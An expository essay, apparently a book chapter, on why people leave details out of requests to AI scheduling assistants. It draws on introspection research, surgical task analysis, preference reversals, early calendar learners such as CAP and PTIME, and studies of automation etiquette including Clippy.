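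They argue that many participants in the studies reviewed by Nisbett and Wilson had no relevant memory to consult. Researchers asked one participant why he had taken more electric shock than average, but he had never compared himself with other people. They asked some questions too late for participants to remember the answer, and others were about how people would have reacted in different circumstances.

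People gave much more accurate reports when researchers asked about what they were attending to. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, participants stated a rule before placing each card, and they followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, their reasons fitted their placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But these participants were deliberately working out a rule, while someone arranging her five-hundredth coffee meeting does it more automatically, much as she would add 3 and 4. The two papers therefore disagree less about well-practiced routines than their titles suggest.

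Ericsson and Simon's account also gives some guidance on how to ask. It contrasts general questions about method with a technique that asks about one remembered event. Interviewers using this technique asked pilots returning from combat to think of an occasion when they had felt acutely disoriented, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt. An assistant could similarly ask "Where did you go the last time you met a client for coffee?" instead of "How do you choose cafés?" The user can answer the first question from memory, without needing a theory of her own behavior.

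Ericsson and Simon also quote the psychologist Duncker, who wrote in 1945 that a spoken record of someone's thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". The assistant can give some weight to the scheduling rules a user dictates, but it shouldn't conclude that a detail is unimportant just because the user left it out.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Researchers have measured such omissions mainly in surgery, where experts regularly explain a practiced skill to beginners. *Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods for recovering the steps and decisions a skill involves. The interviewer takes the expert through a task, often using a recording, and asks at each point what she was deciding and what else she could have done.

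In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons, all recognized as outstanding teachers, as they taught colonoscopy to junior doctors. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. Afterwards each surgeon described the procedure again from memory, then went through the film with an interviewer. From these interviews the researchers listed 26 essential steps and 14 or 16 decisions (the article gives both figures), and compared the lists with what the surgeons had said while teaching.

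| | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The surgeons were told to be thorough, so they were less likely to leave things out to save effort, as people do in short requests. Still, the figures probably overstate how much they couldn't say. A surgeon has little reason to describe a step that the junior doctor is watching, or a decision that doesn't come up during the operation. The lists also came from the same three surgeons through a single interviewer, and there was no independent standard to check them against.

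Later studies found omissions of similar size. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), surgeons described how to insert an emergency shunt into an artery in the thigh. Those who spoke without any aid left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The surgeon who had the full interview gave a much more complete account, but because there was only one such surgeon, the difference could be due to the surgeon as much as to the method.

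*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measures more directly what good questions can add. When three experts taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, they omitted an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, which still left out about a third. The experts may have been unable to describe some of the missing steps. Others may have been steps that other surgeons do differently, since the full list also drew on interviews with further surgeons.

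If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a surgeon prompted for her reasons may supply a plausible step that she doesn't use. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, offer some reassurance that the steps recovered by prompting are worth teaching. They randomly assigned 26 trainees to learn cricothyrotomy from either the usual course or one based on interviews with six surgeons. The second group scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, and the first scored 15.14. However, the groups had different instructors, and the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the new course, so the second group had in effect been taught what the test measured.

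Interviews of this kind also take a long time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 30 hours, the time a user would lose to 3,600 errors of thirty seconds each. At the four errors a day of the earlier illustration, the user would need 900 working days to recover that time, even if the interview prevented every error. An AI assistant could do the analyst's share of the work cheaply, but the user would still have to answer the questions.

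### Whether technical knowledge is any different

All of this evidence about omissions comes from surgeons. Surgery is clearly a technical skill, so the evidence may not support the claim that everyday requests are hard to specify because they depend on tacit knowledge.

Programmers learned the same thing when they built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs imitated a specialist's judgment by applying a large set of if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford system that recommended antibiotics, used several hundred. Engineers interviewed specialists to obtain the rules, which was among the slowest parts of the work. A specialist might diagnose a case correctly and then state a rule that led to a different diagnosis. This difficulty became known as the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*, and some researchers turned to indirect methods, such as having experts rate how similar two concepts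 were and inferring from the ratings how the experts organized their subject.

The knowledge may not differ much between the two kinds of task, but they differ in how many other sources a learner can turn to when the expert leaves something out. A student of surgery has textbooks, slides, demonstrations, supervised practice and colleagues who do the operation slightly differently. She also shares a vocabulary with everyone in the room, so they all know which bend in the colon "splenic flexure" refers to. There is no comparable term for the kind of café that shows respect for a senior colleague without seeming stiff.

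The instructor of Campbell and colleagues' control group had not taken part in the interviews or seen the material based on them. After the usual slides, demonstration, practice and feedback, his trainees still carried out about 80% of the steps on the checklist. In the 2014 study of the same operation, experts put only about half of the actions into words while teaching. The comparison is loose because the checklists and teachers differed, but it suggests that trainees learn much of what the experts leave out from somewhere else.

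Documents are also more easily worth the effort of writing in technical work, because one good account of cricothyrotomy can serve every hospital that teaches it. An account of how a user likes to meet Dana helps only that user, and it may stop being useful when Dana changes jobs.

The two kinds of work overlap, though. Executive assistants are specialists in scheduling, and some of them write notes for their successors on which meetings can move and whose calls to put through. Many programs contain an odd-looking line that nobody dares to delete because the only person who knew its purpose has left. If documents and training are what matter, an assistant with good handover notes should make fewer wrong guesses about coffee, and a coding agent should make more wrong guesses in a program without documentation or tests.

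Tacit knowledge mainly affects two factors in the earlier formula, $e$ and $d$. When nothing is written down, the assistant has fewer places to look up missing details and so gets more of them wrong, which raises $e$. Because scheduling is a ubiquitous expertise, the user notices more of the errors, which raises $d$. None of these studies measured scheduling, so the size of either effect is unknown. Tacit knowledge gives little reason to think that $G$, the number of open details that matter, is larger for everyday requests.

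## How preferences change with the occasion, and what past behaviour shows

An assistant that can't get a rule by asking the user could instead keep a list of her preferences, such as mornings over afternoons, half an hour over an hour, and cafés near the other person's office. The list saves her some typing and will suit many of her coffee meetings, but it fails when her preferences depend on whom she is meeting, how far ahead she is planning or how full her week is.

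### Why a fixed list fails

Suppose she likes to see her manager at 8 a.m., before the manager's day fills up, and a colleague of her own rank at 2 p.m., when both of them want a break. A simple assistant might score each possible meeting by adding points for the hour to points for the person:

$$S = u(\text{hour}) + v(\text{person})$$

For the manager, 8 a.m. scores higher than 2 p.m. only if $u(\text{8 a.m.}) + v(\text{manager})$ is greater than $u(\text{2 p.m.}) + v(\text{manager})$. The manager's points appear on both sides and cancel, so $u(\text{8 a.m.})$ must be greater than $u(\text{2 p.m.})$. For the colleague, 2 p.m. has to score higher, so by the same cancellation $u(\text{2 p.m.})$ must be greater than $u(\text{8 a.m.})$. No set of points satisfies both conditions. Adding terms for the place or the weekday doesn't help, because they cancel too.

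Keeping one list for managers and another for colleagues solves this until other circumstances matter too, such as whether the meeting is by video, whether it falls on a Friday and whether the user has a deadline that week. Four yes-or-no circumstances need 16 lists and ten need 1,024, and few people hold enough meetings to fill them.

Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007) found similar variety when they interviewed managers, administrators and researchers at their own institute, SRI International, and asked them to keep a diary of their meeting requests for a week. In *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, they report that people drew on a common set of considerations, including a meeting's urgency, their relationship to the host and how often the meeting had already been moved, but differed greatly in how much weight they gave each one.

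### SRI's model of meeting preferences

SRI built the scheduling assistant PTIME as part of CALO, a large project funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. An early version ranked times with a weighted sum of features such as the meeting's start and end times. This was adequate when the calendar had plenty of room, but less useful when every option meant compromising on part of the request.

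Berry and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks for 90 minutes with Bob and Chris on Tuesday afternoon when the three have no such time free. Some people in her place would take an hour that afternoon, while others, like Alice, would rather have the full 90 minutes in the morning. To rank such compromises, the 2007 model scores each candidate schedule on seven criteria:

- how well it fits the requested time window
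- the length of the meeting
- overlaps and conflicts with other meetings
- the location
- who can attend
- changes to existing meetings
- the preferences of the other people involved

It combines the scores with a *Choquet integral*, a generalization of the weighted sum that allows criteria to interact. SRI used the second-order form, which covers interactions between pairs of criteria but not between three or more:

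$$F(z_1,\dots,z_n) = \sum_{i} a_i z_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}} a_{ij}\,\min(z_i, z_j)$$

$z_i$ is how well the schedule satisfies criterion $i$, and $a_i$, between 0 and 1, is that criterion's importance. $a_{ij}$ ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when two criteria are complements, so that doing well on one is worth more when the other is also satisfied, and negative when they are substitutes, so that one can stand in for the other. Seven criteria require 28 coefficients, 7 for importance and 21 for the pairs, compared with about $2^7$, or 128, for a model that covers every combination of criteria.

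The table applies the formula to Alice's problem with invented scores for two of the criteria, the time window and the length. It adds a third option, a 75-minute meeting that starts late in the morning and runs into the afternoon.

| Option | Window | Length | Weighted sum (0.5, 0.5) | Complements (0.3, 0.3, pair +0.4) | Substitutes (0.7, 0.7, pair −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, afternoon | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
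| 90 minutes, morning | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 75 minutes, around noon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

People who see the criteria as complements prefer the noon compromise, while those who see them as substitutes would rather get one thing exactly right and give up the other. No weighted sum can represent either preference, because the compromise lies halfway between the other two options on both criteria. Its score is therefore always the average of theirs, so it can never come strictly first or last.

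The model still can't solve the problem of the manager and the colleague. The effective weight of the window is $a_1 + a_{12}$ when the window is less well satisfied than the length, and $a_1$ otherwise. For the person with complements, the weight is therefore 0.7 or 0.3, depending on how good the length is. A Choquet integral is normally *monotone*, which means that improving one criterion never lowers the total, so both weights must be zero or more. An early hour can therefore matter more, less or not at all as another criterion changes, but it can't turn from an advantage into a drawback.

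(The permitted ranges for the coefficients don't guarantee this by themselves. With $a_1 = 0.3$ and $a_{12} = -0.4$, the weight would sometimes be −0.1, and a better fit would make the schedule worse. A monotone version has to exclude such combinations.)

The direction has to come from how the assistant calculates $z_i$. PTIME's users could type "prefer early" or "prefer 3pm" into a request, and an 8 a.m. slot would then score well for the manager and badly for the colleague. This works only because the user has stated the detail. The model itself weighs the requested hour against the length, the place and the people who can come.

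Users could not be expected to enter 28 coefficients, so PTIME let each user describe her general preferences in a series of optional panels. In one of them, she sorted the criteria into four groups. The software turned her answers into statements such as "overlap matters more than length", then into inequalities between coefficients. It chose the values by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. If her statements contradicted one another, the software loosened or dropped some of them without asking her, because SRI thought the confusion of involving her would outweigh the benefit. If she gave no preferences, every criterion counted equally and none interacted.

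Berry and colleagues at SRI decided against asking users to choose between sample schedules during setup, partly because invented examples are hard to judge. A user would have to imagine several people's calendars and preferences before she could choose sensibly. PTIME could learn from her choices between real schedules later anyway, and a short setup let her start using it immediately.

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on self-explanation give a reason to doubt people's general statements about their preferences. In SRI's first tests, the preferences users entered in the panels correlated only weakly with their "true" preferences.

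### Preferences that take shape during the question

Calling a preference "true" implies that the user had a ranking before anyone asked for it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering. He thinks the evidence mostly supports the view that preferences don't exist until someone asks for them, over the view that people report existing preferences, accurately or not.

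Much of the evidence comes from gambles. On the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered visitors pairs of bets like this one, played with chips worth 25 cents:

- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When visitors chose one to play, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the big prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the prize, because both are amounts of money, while choosing draws more attention to the odds.

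The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments and ran their own study, but the reversals persisted. Reversals also occur in choices that don't involve gambling. In a study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, yet 75% put a higher cash value on the later payment.

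An assistant may therefore learn different rankings from the same person depending on whether it asks "Tuesday at ten or Wednesday at three?" or "How much do you like mornings, from 1 to 10?", and neither ranking is clearly the real one. The better question is the one that most resembles the decision the assistant is about to make. For a coffee invitation, that is a choice between actual times.

The number of options can also affect what the user chooses. Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993) that people switch between methods of deciding according to the task, trading accuracy against effort. The user may compare three cafés on distance, noise and price, but if there are thirty, she may first discard everything more than ten minutes away, including a place she would have picked from the shorter list.

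Seeing the options can also prompt people to state preferences they hadn't thought to mention. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues give an imagined example in *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*. A user, Helen, asks for a group meeting early next week, and the assistant, PTIME, replies that the request conflicts with her other commitments. It offers four alternatives, one of which overlaps with a seminar. Helen mentions only then that she doesn't mind some overlaps, and she asks for more options like that one.

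Not all preferences change this easily. Some of the people SRI interviewed couldn't meet on Friday afternoons because of child care, and rewording the question wouldn't have changed that. People know constraints like these before anyone asks. Slovic also reports that preference reversals eventually disappeared in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Scheduling involves repetition, but the feedback is vague and nobody loses money for preferring Tuesday in one message and Wednesday in the next.

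### The free week that never comes

Preferences can also change between making a plan and carrying it out. *Time Perception and Retirement Saving* (Zauberman and Kim, 2010) summarizes experiments by Zauberman and Lynch (2005) on *resource slack*, their term for the surplus of time or money a person expects to have for a task. Participants generally expected to have more spare time in the future than at present. They expected the same of money, but less strongly.

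Because of this difference, they discounted future commitments of time more than future commitments of money. An hour next month seemed a smaller sacrifice than an hour today. The pattern reversed when people expected their spare money to grow more than their spare time, for instance because a raise was coming.

Suppose Dana invites a user to speak to her team in four weeks, and the talk is worth 40 points to the user. Preparing and giving it would take time worth 50 points in an ordinary week, but that week looks empty, so the user values the time at 30 points and accepts. When the week arrives, it is as full as any other, and the user is 10 points worse off than if she had declined. An assistant that learns from her acceptance will conclude that she likes giving talks.

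People may also attend to different features of an event as it gets closer. According to construal level theory, which Zauberman and Kim also describe, people think about how desirable distant events are and how feasible near ones are. Participants picked an easy but less interesting assignment for the near future, and a harder but more interesting one for the distant future. Similarly, a user might ask for the famous café across town three weeks before meeting someone for coffee, then wish that morning that she had picked the one downstairs.

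### Which wish to serve

The assistant then has to decide whether to follow the wish she states now or the one she will probably have on the day. Her later wish will be better informed, because by then she will know how busy she is. If she regrets the talk only because she misjudged her workload, the later wish better reflects what she would have wanted from the start.

But people also regret plans simply because the effort is now close. In retirement saving, Zauberman and Kim's main subject, people sincerely intend to save part of their next raise but find it painful once the money arrives. Zauberman and Kim expect such plans to fail unless people bind themselves in advance. A user who books a 7 a.m. swim may likewise want the assistant to hold her to it, and she could reasonably object if it canceled the first time she seemed reluctant.

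The user's decision also affects Dana, who has reserved a room and told her team. If the user changes her mind on the morning, she loses less herself, but Dana loses more.

For low-stakes tasks, the most defensible course is to follow the user's current instruction while correcting any mistaken forecast behind it. A calendar nearly always looks empty four weeks ahead, but the assistant can see how earlier weeks that looked the same filled up. It could tell her that the week is clear now, but that each of her last six weeks ended up with about twenty meetings. If she still accepts the invitation, she does so with the relevant information, and she can give a new instruction if she later wants to cancel. An assistant that quietly declined because it predicted regret would take both decisions away from her, and she might never find out. The exception is a commitment like the swim, where she has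 said beforehand that her later wish shouldn't count.

### CAP, which learned from the calendar

People struggle to state their preferences and partly make them up when asked, so researchers began early on to infer preferences from what people do. Carnegie Mellon's Calendar Apprentice (CAP) was among the first assistants to try this in daily use. *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell and colleagues, 1994) describes CAP after about five user-years of operation.

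CAP was a calendar program that prompted users for the details of each new meeting, such as its length, place, weekday and hour, and suggested a value for each. The user could accept the suggestion or type something else, and CAP logged the result as a training example. Users had to enter these details anyway, so CAP needed no separate training sessions.

Each night, CAP used the log to build *decision trees*. A decision tree sorts meetings through a series of questions, such as whether the attendee is a student and then whether anyone else is coming, until most of the meetings in each group share the same value. CAP turned each path through a tree into an if-then rule, then tested old and new rules on logged meetings and ranked them together by accuracy. When the user added a meeting, CAP suggested the value given by the highest-ranking rule that fitted it. Over the years CAP learned several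 thousand rules.

Such a rule can make the suggested time depend on who is attending, which an additive score can't do. For example, one list can contain both "if the attendee is the manager, suggest 8 a.m." and "if the attendee is a colleague, suggest 2 p.m." The user can also read these rules more easily than a table of 28 coefficients.

A rule's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the calendar's default. Suppose a rule sets the length of a meeting by who is attending, such as an hour for one-on-one meetings with students, and is right for 40 meetings out of 50. If a default of one hour would have been right for 35 of them, the rule adds a net five correct suggestions. In an office where nearly every meeting takes an hour, a learned rule can be highly accurate and still improve very little on the default.

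CAP learned only from the 180 most recent meetings. A university timetable changes every semester, so last autumn's teaching hours would have misled it in spring. For someone with ten meetings a week, 180 meetings cover 18 weeks, roughly a semester. But a window this short contains few examples of rare occasions. If one meeting in fifty is with an outside visitor, the window holds three or four of them, too few to support a rule. A longer window would include more meetings with visitors but also more outdated habits. SRI's researchers later noted that abrupt changes in users' preferences were a known difficulty with calendars, and planned a learner that would respond to them.

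Mistakes in this design could also reinforce themselves. If the user accepted an hour because it was on the screen and she didn't care, the log recorded an hour, and the next night's trees treated it as her choice.

### PTIME and its learner

PTIME had more to learn from, because it recorded the schedules the user rejected as well as the one she chose. It showed her a list of candidates, typically ten (Yorke-Smith, 2018, *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*), and treated her pick as better than the others. A component called PLIANT learned from these comparisons using a *support vector machine*, which looked for weights that ranked the chosen schedule above the rejected ones as often as possible. At first these weights covered only timing, such as the hour, the weekday and how badly a meeting would break up the rest of the day.

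*Active preference learning for personalized calendar scheduling assistance* (2005) studied the trade-off between suggesting schedules the user would like and learning more about the user's preferences. If the scheduling assistant, PTIME, suggested ten good but nearly identical schedules, the user would be pleased, but its learning component, PLIANT, would learn little. PLIANT would learn more from a list that included an unusual option, such as a Friday evening, but that option would take the place of a more useful one. PTIME suggested a mix of highly ranked schedules and some that were different in kind.

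After SRI adopted the Choquet model, PTIME blended what the user had entered in the panels with what it learned from her picks:

$$F'(Z) = \alpha\,(A \cdot Z) + (1-\alpha)\,(W \cdot Z)$$

$Z$ holds the schedule's scores, including those for pairs of criteria. $A$ holds the coefficients from the panels, and $W$ holds the learned ones. The share $\alpha$ shrank over time, so her stated preferences counted most at the start and her behavior counted more later. This makes sense if her statements are rough but available on the first day, and it assumes that her choices are better evidence in the long run.

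The evaluation couldn't confirm this. When SRI gave PLIANT artificial, perfectly consistent feedback, it converged on the right preferences. With real people, Berry and colleagues couldn't show that coefficients from the panels worked better than random ones, or that learning brought the model closer to what the user wanted. Yet users said they were satisfied, and their trust grew over time.

Both results may have the same cause. An acceptable schedule was usually among the first three on the list, and people may have taken the first acceptable one they saw. If half of all feasible schedules are acceptable, a randomly ordered list will have at least one in its first three 87.5% of the time. A better ranking then can't help much, and a pick from the top of the list shows only that the option was good enough. The model was meant for crowded calendars, but the test had few users and little data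 on the requests where the model would have made a difference.

Each year an independent evaluator also compared CALO with a copy from which the testers had removed everything it had learned. Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, explain why the scores were hard to interpret. One question asked PTIME to rank five times for a meeting, from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m., and an arbitrator who could see everyone's calendar and preferences decided on the correct order. The score used Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one:

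$$\text{score} = 2(\tau + 1)$$

A ranking unrelated to the right answer has a $\tau$ of 0, so it received 2 points out of 4. On questions with two possible answers, a program that always gave the first had a 3 in 8 chance of being right exactly twice in three tries. If it was, it scored 67%, which was higher than the target for the version that had learned.

The participants were SRI employees, who used the system for a week in a dedicated room. Yorke-Smith, one of PTIME's developers, later wrote that the project had concentrated on measuring learning and paid too little attention to whether people found the assistant useful. By 2011 PTIME could handle emailed meeting requests and reserve rooms (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, *PTIME*, 2011), and CALO led to several new companies, including Siri. PTIME's record is therefore poor evidence that learning from choices fails, because the tests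 could hardly have detected success.

### What a calendar leaves out

Suppose a user's calendar shows twenty 8 a.m. meetings with her manager. She may like early meetings, her manager may insist on them, her afternoons may have been full, or 8 a.m. may have been the first slot on a list. All four explanations predict the same twenty entries. This is an *identification problem*, meaning that the data fit several accounts of what someone wants, and more data of the same kind won't show which is correct.

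A small calculation shows how much it matters who chose the hour. Suppose a user who likes mornings picks 8 a.m. 80% of the time when she is free to choose, and a user who dislikes them picks it 20% of the time. One free choice of 8 a.m. then makes it four times as likely, relative to before, that she is a morning person. Now suppose the manager sets the hour for nine meetings out of ten and picks 8 a.m. half the time. The chance of an 8 a.m. entry is

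$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.53$$

for the user who likes mornings and, by the same sum, 0.47 for the one who doesn't. Each entry multiplies the odds by only 1.13. It takes about twelve of them to equal one free choice.

An assistant that overlooks the manager's role in setting the hour will be far too confident. After three 8 a.m. entries it will multiply the odds by 64, when the correct factor is about 1.4. If the manager always sets the hour, the correct factor is exactly 1, however many meetings the calendar contains.

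Oh and Smith (2005), in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*, started from the economist Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference*, under which a person who picks one available option over another shows that she prefers it. They then gave less weight to choices that other pressures might have distorted. A time the user proposed got a weight of $1 - D$, where $D$ is the share of her calendar that was already full. If three-quarters of her slots were taken, her proposal got a weight of one quarter, because her favorite times had probably gone. If she refused a time that was free on her calendar, the refusal got full weight as evidence against that time. They also separated meetings by the rank of the person who called them, assuming that people get their way more often with those below them.

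They tested the method on a simulated office of four software agents with known preferences. Schedules made with the learned preferences were nearly as good as those made with the real ones, differing by less than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Learning user preferences in distributed calendar scheduling*, an earlier account of the work, calls the experiments a proof of principle, which is fair because the simulated agents all followed the negotiating rule that the learner assumed, and their preferences for each hour never changed. The experiment shows that the method can recover a preference when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for people.

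Past scheduling choices may often fail to show what a user prefers. The share of the calendar that is full is a crude measure, because a user with only two free slots may still have her favorite hour among them. She may also refuse a free 3 p.m. slot, however much she likes that hour, because she has to collect a child from school, which isn't in the calendar. Oh and Smith also assumed that when someone cancels one meeting to make room for another, the new one matters more to her, but people often cancel on a close friend because the friend will forgive them.

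Preferences are hard to infer from past behaviour because of what the record leaves out, not because of the learning method. Agents in 2026 therefore still face this problem, even though they can read a user's emails and app activity as well as her calendar. The extra sources help when they preserve the circumstances of a choice. For example, an email thread may show that the user first asked for 10 a.m. and her manager proposed 8 a.m., while the calendar shows only the time they agreed on.

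## Manners as part of the task

An email thread can show that the manager named 8 a.m., but not whether the user felt able to refuse, which is a question of manners. An assistant needs good manners both toward the user, whom it may interrupt, question or advise, and toward Dana and other people it deals with on the user's behalf. Users seldom say in a request what manners they expect in either case.

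*Automation etiquette* is how a system interrupts, advises and addresses people, judged by social expectations. The best-known experiment on it used a program with no face, voice or name.

### Patient and impatient advice on a flight simulator

Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, asked whether manners affect serious technical work, where many people assume manners are unnecessary. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a flight simulator in which they had to diagnose engine faults while steering with a joystick and managing the fuel by hand. A program monitored the engine readings and sent text messages advising them which ones to check.

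The advice was correct for either 8 faults out of 10 or 6 out of 10, and the program had either a patient or an impatient style. The patient version gave five seconds' warning before it advised, gave no advice if the person was already making the check, and waited for one check to end before suggesting the next. The impatient version gave no warning, told people to do what they were already doing, and urged them to start the next check before they had finished the current one.

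Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the advice was more reliable. They also did better with the patient program, at both levels of reliability. With a patient program that was right 6 times out of 10, they did almost as well as with an impatient one that was right 8 times out of 10. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern.

Parasuraman and Miller ran a control group of four people to test whether any interruption, polite or not, distracts a busy pilot. This group received only general reminders, such as to keep flying well but not forget the engine, some at considerate moments and others at intrusive ones. Reliability still affected diagnosis and trust, but intrusiveness had no significant effect on either. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that the harm in the main experiment came from rudeness, meaning specific and redundant instructions that felt like being told to hurry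 up.

Four people are too few to support that conclusion, since a moderate effect of intrusiveness could easily have gone unnoticed. General reminders are also easier to ignore than specific ones, as Parasuraman and Miller point out. They call their results preliminary and based on a small sample, and they warn that courtesy may mean something different on a flight deck than in an office. They also say that a pleasant manner cannot replace accuracy, because people did best with a program that was both patient and reliable.

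The patient style combined three habits, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. An assistant arranging the coffee could decide on each one separately. It could wait until the user has finished the email she is writing, avoid suggesting a message to Dana while the user is typing one, and hold its question about the café until the user has chosen a day.

Staying silent can also be bad manners. Parasuraman and Miller describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its GPS antenna frayed. The autopilot kept steering by an estimate that ignored wind and tide, and the system did not signal the loss prominently. In their interpretation, the officers took the lack of a warning to mean that all was well, because a human navigator would have spoken up. An assistant that gets no reply from Dana should likewise tell the user, who will otherwise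 assume that the coffee meeting is going ahead.

### The same question when little is at stake

The effect might not carry over to errands, where a mistake such as picking the wrong café endangers nobody. In a Clemson University master's thesis, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) tested this with 204 students. About half of them played a taxi dispatcher and the rest a battlefield commander. The task was otherwise the same. Participants had ten seconds to find the closest pair on a map, either a taxi and a customer or a friendly and an enemy unit. An automated aid listed the possible pairs and was right 60% or 80% of the time.

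After each round, students received a message about their choice. The polite version praised correct answers and apologized when reporting mistakes. The rude version confirmed correct answers without praise and blamed students for wrong ones, as in "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

In the low-stakes taxi task, students who received rude messages chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for those who received polite ones. In the battlefield task, the figures were nearly the same, at 65.3% and 65.6%. However, students found the work more demanding when the messages were rude, mainly in the battlefield task.

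This contradicts Parasuraman and Miller less than it seems to. They varied the timing of advice given before a decision, while Guyton varied the wording of comments made after one, so his rude messages did not interrupt anyone. The rude messages were also shorter, and they were bright red when the student was wrong. Guyton suggests that they may have been clearer feedback or added useful pressure to a dull task.

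The gap of 4.6 percentage points is also less certain than it looks. Guyton's tests appear to count each student's four blocks of trials as separate observations, about 820 in all, although blocks from the same student are bound to be similar. And students saw little difference in stakes between his two tasks, rating the battlefield task 14.8 and the taxi task 13.9 on a combined score for importance, consequences and pressure.

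*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, the published version from catlab, explains in its abstract that rude messages made people less sure of themselves and more reliant on the aid. This improved their results when the aid was at its best, meaning that it ranked the options and was right 80% of the time.

If this is correct, a brusque assistant might get its proposals accepted faster. Faster acceptance helps when the assistant knows better than the user, as the aid often did in a ten-second map search. But the user usually knows better about Dana, and if she doubts her own judgment, she may approve a café that she would otherwise have recognized as wrong.

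The students also had to finish 200 rounds to earn their course credit, whatever they thought of the messages, whereas someone who dislikes a household assistant can turn it off.

### Why people rejected Clippy

Many people turned off Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated helper introduced with Office 97. Its default character was a paper clip, soon known as Clippy. Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy*, a memoir by one of the managers responsible, explains that the team wanted to imitate the office "guru", the colleague who knows the software and can look over your shoulder and see where you went wrong.

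Clippy's most notorious prompt appeared when somebody typed "Dear", a name and a line break. It said the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Anyone who accepted got a complicated series of forms, with options that mostly went unused. The memoir calls this prompt "really the mistake", because it appeared during one of the simplest things people do in Word.

Like the impatient program in the flight simulator, Clippy offered instruction to people who were already doing the task. *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz's Stanford thesis, combined interviews with Word users and an experiment. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz considered the letter prompt Clippy's main fault and concluded that such helpers should follow human etiquette and leave users feeling in control. Some users, though, found Clippy helpful, or at least entertaining.

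Repetition made Clippy more annoying. A human colleague would stop offering help after hearing "no, thanks" twice, but SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy* notes that even beginners grew tired of seeing the same suggestion repeatedly. It cites a Microsoft engineer who said the design was optimized for first-time use.

Experiments don't support the conclusion that assistants should never volunteer anything. In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko had 49 students edit a document in an unfamiliar program. Some had a printed manual, some could ask a talking face on the screen for help, and some had a face that also gave unrequested advice. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled the face, so the advice was competent, and it covered each command at most once.

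Of the 15 students who received unrequested advice, 12 liked it. Of the 18 whose assistant only answered questions, just four thought they would welcome suggestions. All the students knew Clippy and had decidedly negative opinions of it. They seem to have objected to the unrequested advice they remembered, which was often poor, and to have expected more of the same. However, the advice didn't make anyone faster, as the three groups took about equally long.

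In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) tested deliberately flawed versions of the assistant with 51 students. When half of its answers were wrong, students rated the answers 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.4 for a competent assistant. When half of its unrequested suggestions were irrelevant, they rated the suggestions 4.2 instead of 4.6, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about ten. People may expect less of advice they didn't ask for. It also mattered that students could ignore the voice and keep working, whereas several complained that Clippy covered their tools or had to be dealt with first. A single session can't show how they would have felt after a month of irrelevant suggestions.

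An assistant's tone can win people over briefly even if its help doesn't improve. In a test described by Gizmodo, a modified Clippy invited users to complain about the software and urged them to be harsher. All 25 people who saw it were delighted. But they saw only a demonstration, and an assistant that sides with an annoyed user still hasn't solved her problem. Microsoft switched off the real Clippy by default in Office XP and removed it in Office 2007, according to Encyc's *Office Assistant*.

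Whether an interruption is rude also depends on who receives it. *Emerging Norms* (Grudin, 2001) reports a late-1990s study of online calendars at the aircraft maker Boeing. Engineers and other staff who worked alone for long stretches loved the reminders that popped up before meetings. An administrator who kept two managers' calendars found the reminders useless because all three knew their schedules by heart, and she asked Grudin to tell the developers to remove the feature. In a related survey at Microsoft, 93% of staff without subordinates called reminders important, compared with 60% of administrators.

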